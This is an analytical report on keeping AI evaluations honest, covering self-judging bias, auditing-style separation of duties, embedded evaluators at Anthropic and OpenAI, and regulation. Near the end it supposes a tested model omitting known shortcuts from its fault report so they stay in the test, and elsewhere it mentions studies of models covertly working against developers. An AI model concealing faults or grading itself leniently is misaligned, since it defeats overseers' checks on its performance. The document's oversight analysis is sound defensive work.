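Excluding the tested model from judging can leave only judges that are worse at the task. Suppose model X gets 90 of 100 lease questions right, and the best remaining judge, which has no answer key, gets 80 right. They are both right on 78, so the judge wrongly rejects 12 of X's correct answers. If it also passes 4 wrong answers that match its own, X scores 82. Model Y gets 80 right. Y and the judge are both right on 74, and the judge passes 8 of Y's wrong answers that match its own. Y also scores 82, so X's 10-point lead disappears without any favouritism.

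Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order, which is worse than a tie. This happens on questions with two options when each model gets every question right that the judge gets right, plus others, because each additional correct answer is another disagreement with the judge. A panel of weaker judges would have the same problem if they all failed the same questions.

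Letting the strongest model judge every model, including itself, may therefore do less harm. GPT-5's self-preference on HealthBench was worth 4.6 points, less than X loses in this example. Experts could then label a sample of the judge's verdicts on each model's answers, including its own, and correct each model's score separately. This costs more than excluding the model, and the limit on savings applies in full, because a model judging itself is never more accurate than the model it judges. If there is no money for the labels, an evaluator could publish scores from both the strongest judge and an unrelated panel, and treat any ranking that differs between them as unsettled.

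## Outside evaluators and the separation of duties

A developer that corrects its judge with a panel or human labels still chooses the panel, pays for the labels and decides what to publish. Separation of duties, the rule that no single party may both produce a piece of work and approve it, would take some of those decisions away. The rule is best developed in financial auditing, where an outside accounting firm checks a company's accounts before investors rely on them.

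### Why auditors may not build a client's accounting system

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron went bankrupt the next year after publishing misleading accounts, and in 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act bars accounting firms from selling certain services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. Those systems turn a company's records into the figures that the auditor later checks.

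If an accounting firm misunderstands a tax rule when it builds a client's payroll software, it will probably misunderstand the rule again when it audits the payroll, and find nothing wrong. This can happen even if the firm is honest. Similarly, a model can write a wrong answer key and then repeat the mistake when it takes the test, without any motive to do so.

The Act also limits financial and employment ties. Independent directors, not managers, hire the auditor and set its fee. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. A firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive worked on its audit as the firm's employee within the past year.

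Evaluation infrastructure resembles a financial information system because it turns raw results into figures that other people rely on. An outside evaluator that built a developer's test software and then vouched for the scores would be auditing its own work. Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to debug the model's own evaluations is closer to letting an employee edit the program that calculates their bonus. Companies may build their own accounting systems, but their internal controls should prevent that kind of access.

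The comparison is weaker on methods. Accountants check accounts against published standards. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature for AI companies, because they don't make standardised claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. That is a good objection to auditing a claim that a model is safe. It applies much less to claims about how a company made a test, such as which model wrote the questions or whether the grader prompt changed after the first results, because an outsider could check those against dated records.

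Changing firms also adds less independence when models do the work. A new accounting firm brings in different people, but another developer's model may share many of the first model's mistakes, as the panels of judges did. And a person has to take responsibility for the result, because a model can't lose a licence for careless work as an accountant can.

### Who may do what

The evidence on bias suggests stricter limits for some jobs than for others. One possible assignment is:

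| Job | Tested model | Predecessor | Another developer's model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the aim | No part | No part | May point out gaps | Decides |
| Write tasks | None that count towards its score | May draft some | May draft some | Sets the mix and writes the answer key |
| Write rubrics | No part | May suggest additions | May suggest additions | Writes the first draft and fixes the final version |
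| Judge | Only with human labels to correct it | Only with human labels to correct it | Main judge, after a check for shared mistakes | Labels a random sample of each model's answers |
| Change the infrastructure | May report faults | May write changes | May review changes | Approves every change that could affect a score |
| Report | May comment under its own name | May check the draft against the records | May check the draft against the records | Writes and signs it |

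The tested model has no part in the answer key because wrong keys caused most of the bias in the *Silencer* experiments. People write the first draft of the rubric so that it doesn't repeat a model's omissions. The rule on judging is looser because human labels can correct a judge's average error.

Fault reports from the tested model need hardly any restriction, because engineers can check them without having to trust the model. For example, if the model reports that a time limit is cutting off its answers, an engineer can run the test again and see.

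### One release under these rules

The hypothetical company is about to release version 2 of its lease chatbot. It still has version 1 and can rent a competitor's model. It hires two tenancy lawyers and puts an engineer who did not help train version 2 in charge of the test software.

The lawyers choose the aim, which is accurate advice that sends tenants to a lawyer when necessary. To keep their criteria from drifting later, they first practise on 20 spare questions, using unlabelled answers from version 1 and two competitors. When they are satisfied, and before anyone runs version 2, they finalise the rubric and grader prompt and leave a dated copy with someone outside the company.

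Of the 200 questions, 80 come from tenants' forums, version 1 drafts 60 and the competitor's model drafts 60. The lawyers write all the answers. The company scores each group of questions separately to check whether the source of a question affects the score. If version 2 gets 82% on the questions from version 1 and 74% on the rest, while unrelated chatbots do equally well on both, the extra 8 points probably come from the relationship between the two versions.

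The competitor's model grades the answers. This creates another conflict of interest if the competitor's chatbot is in the ranking, so the lawyers label 100 answers from each of the two leading chatbots and use the labels to correct each chatbot's score separately. Labeling takes six minutes an answer, or 20 hours in total.

Version 2's first score is a disappointing 61%. Version 1, working as a coding assistant, finds that the software rejects some correct answers because of their format, and writes a fix. Before approving it, the engineer writes down which chatbots' scores should change and in which direction. She tries the fix on 50 stored answers that the lawyers have already marked, then reruns every chatbot, not just version 2. If she cannot explain what the code does, she sends it back, because human approval would otherwise do little to stop fixes that the approver doesn't understand.

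The lawyers may still add a criterion after reading version 2's answers, provided the company regrades every chatbot and publishes both sets of scores. The dated copy lets an outsider confirm which criterion came later.

### Audit cards

The company's report also has to disclose which models did which jobs. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a format that could hold this information. An audit card justifies the choices behind an evaluation, states its assumptions and limitations, and covers six features. The researchers wrote the feature on auditors' identity with people in mind, but it is easy to extend to models:

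| Feature | What the card reports | Possible entry for the lease test |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | Two tenancy lawyers. Version 1 and a competitor's model drafted 60 questions each |
| What | The aim and scope, and when the results go out of date | Advice on home rentals in one country, to be repeated after any retraining |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | The competitor's model graded the answers, and the lawyers labelled 100 from each leading chatbot |
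| Access | Access to the system, and the time, computing and money available | The release version with its safeguards on, for four weeks |
| Integrity | How the company chose and paid the auditors | The company chose the lawyers and paid them by the hour |
| Review | Independent checks, and how to report a mistake | Version 1 wrote one change to the software, and a named engineer approved it |

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on each feature. The average was 1.25 for saying what the evaluation covered but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. The three reports that scored 1 on integrity were all by developers and covered Cohere's Aya and Google's Gemini models. The other 17 scored 0, including all seven by outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

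These scores measure what the reports disclosed, so a reader can't tell from a zero whether an evaluator had a conflict of interest. Outside evaluators have since become much more open about their terms.

### METR staff at Anthropic

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model for a short time before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Faults in a test can come from those procedures too, and an evaluator who receives only the finished model cannot see who wrote the company's tests or how often staff changed them.

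In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR what it calls employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). For a 2025 review, METR had worked from internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Access to internal tools lets METR's staff look for evidence that nobody thought to send them.

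METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic has no veto, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions. In METR's first large report from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

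The report identifies the important evidence METR could not discuss, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material. Readers therefore know how much to take on trust, which is better than a silent omission but does not replace the evidence. METR began this work in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new access. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and later reports may contain more if it uses that power more narrowly.

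METR takes no payment from Anthropic. In August 2026, it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments from other sources over six months. By contrast, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The paper also reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic has said evaluation funding should come from pooled or government funds, which don't yet exist for this purpose. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture's contract fits the second condition poorly.

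Evaluators that refuse payment can still have other ties to AI companies. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that accountants' independence rules would probably force METR to withdraw. He also points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR cannot order changes, unlike the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators.

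Gyges is right about authority, but he goes too far in concluding that METR is no meaningful check, because its staff have criticised Anthropic in public when friendship or access might have kept them quiet. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was small and poorly framed. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

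### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). All four may publish, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

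| Assessor | Access | Scope | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with limits on what employees said |
| Goodfire | Researchers working inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own tools for analysing models' internals | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |
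| METR | Snapshots, training records and monitoring records from one large training run | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Its assessment, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, their written reasoning and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models only |

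Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. The work may well make the models safer. But if Goodfire helps debug a training run and later evaluates that run, it will be auditing its own work, which the accountants' rule forbids.

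Apollo Research and OpenAI have previously worked together to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Testing a method creates a weaker tie than designing it, but readers should know about this work when they read Apollo's conclusions on training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides the equipment and approves the staff. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

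### Do they cover tests that models helped to make?

Neither arrangement explicitly covers the use of models in building tests. In its assessment at Anthropic, METR studied how much AI speeds up the company's research and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent acceleration. That research presumably includes work on evaluations, but measuring how much faster this work goes does not show whether it favours the model being tested. The October access is broad enough for METR to investigate this if it chooses.

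At OpenAI, Transluce comes closest because it studies the tests themselves. It can read many transcripts from earlier evaluations, so it could rescore a sample with a different judge to check whether the original scoring was too lenient. To find out whether models wrote the tasks or changed the software, it would also need the code's history and a list of the models involved. It could request both, and it would be useful for readers to know if either request was refused.

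Two of OpenAI's restrictions could still hide the answer. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An engineer's remark that "the model wrote most of this test" is the kind of information that comes up only in conversation. But Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. If one of them was grading OpenAI's tests too generously, Transluce could tell the board's committee but perhaps not the public.

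### What the EU and California require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, must have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside testing if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, they must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access for further testing.

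California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, does not require outside evaluation. Large developers have to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they also have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

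Neither has a specific rule on tests that models write, grade or repair. The EU's Code does require evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, and a heavily biased judge would fail that standard if anyone detected the bias. Developers must also send the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Reading them could expose a ridiculous question or an obviously wrong verdict. But five examples would probably not reveal a judge that wrongly passes one answer in 20, because the chance that none of the five contains a mistake is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

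A company could therefore let the tested model write every question in its internal tests and still comply with both sets of rules. Outside evaluators could use the same model to write theirs. The problem extends beyond these rules. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks and found that most gave little guidance on rigorous reporting. The easiest fix would be to require developers to list the models that helped make or grade each test, which they could do without revealing the questions.

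### Time and secrecy

METR's assessment of a single question at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about six person-months, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Apollo's pilot will take 24 person-months. Anthropic reported on Mythos 5.1 in September and released Mythos 5.2 in November, so a model can easily be out of date before a four-month assessment of it ends. Evaluators may use their time better by checking the developer's process than by checking one model, because the same test software and judges are often reused for the next one.

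Each additional evaluator is also another place from which secrets can leak. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through a part of its system it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses. Having evaluators work on a developer's premises and equipment reduces this risk but makes them more dependent on the developer.

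Outside evaluators also depend on developers for the models they use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the assessment, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* mentions similar help from OpenAI and xAI. METR used Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data, so Claude models probably helped to analyse evidence about how much Claude models speed up Anthropic's research.

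Nothing suggests that this biased METR's findings, but it could have, because the result depended heavily on the method. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A model that helps choose the method could change the result substantially without making an arithmetic error. METR could guard against this by choosing the method before seeing the results, as the lawyers do in the lease test.

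Switching to a competitor's model would be difficult. Anthropic is unlikely to let an evaluator send its confidential training data to OpenAI, or vice versa. An evaluator could run an open model on the developer's own computers, which would keep the data private, but the best open models are some months behind.

### Weaker checkers

Keeping the tested model out of a task often means giving the task to a less capable model. In the clearest example, older Claude models missed shortcuts in Mythos 5.1's training environments. A strict ban on using the newest model to look for such faults could leave them in place longer.

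Separating the search for faults from the decision that a test is sound avoids much of this drawback. The tested model can do the searching, because an engineer can confirm any fault it reports. A report of no shortcuts is much weaker evidence. There may be none, the model may have missed them, or in the worst case it may have left them out so that they stay in the test. The decision to use the test should therefore rest on other evidence.

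Some of that evidence can come from comparing two checkers. Suppose version 2 of the lease chatbot finds 12 faults in a test, a competitor's model finds 15, and 9 of these are the same. If the two search independently and all faults are equally easy to find, then:

estimated faults = faults found by the first × faults found by the second ÷ faults found by both = 12 × 15 ÷ 9 = 20

Together the two models have found 18 of an estimated 20 faults, so about 2 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is too low when the models have the same blind spots. If there were 10 more faults that neither model could find, the estimate would still be 20, but the true number would be 30.

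Planting faults of kinds that models tend to miss would give a better idea of the blind spots. If people hide ten such faults in a copy of the test and the two models together find only four, the company should not trust an estimate that only two remain. The company would then need a person, or a checker stronger than either model, to read the code.
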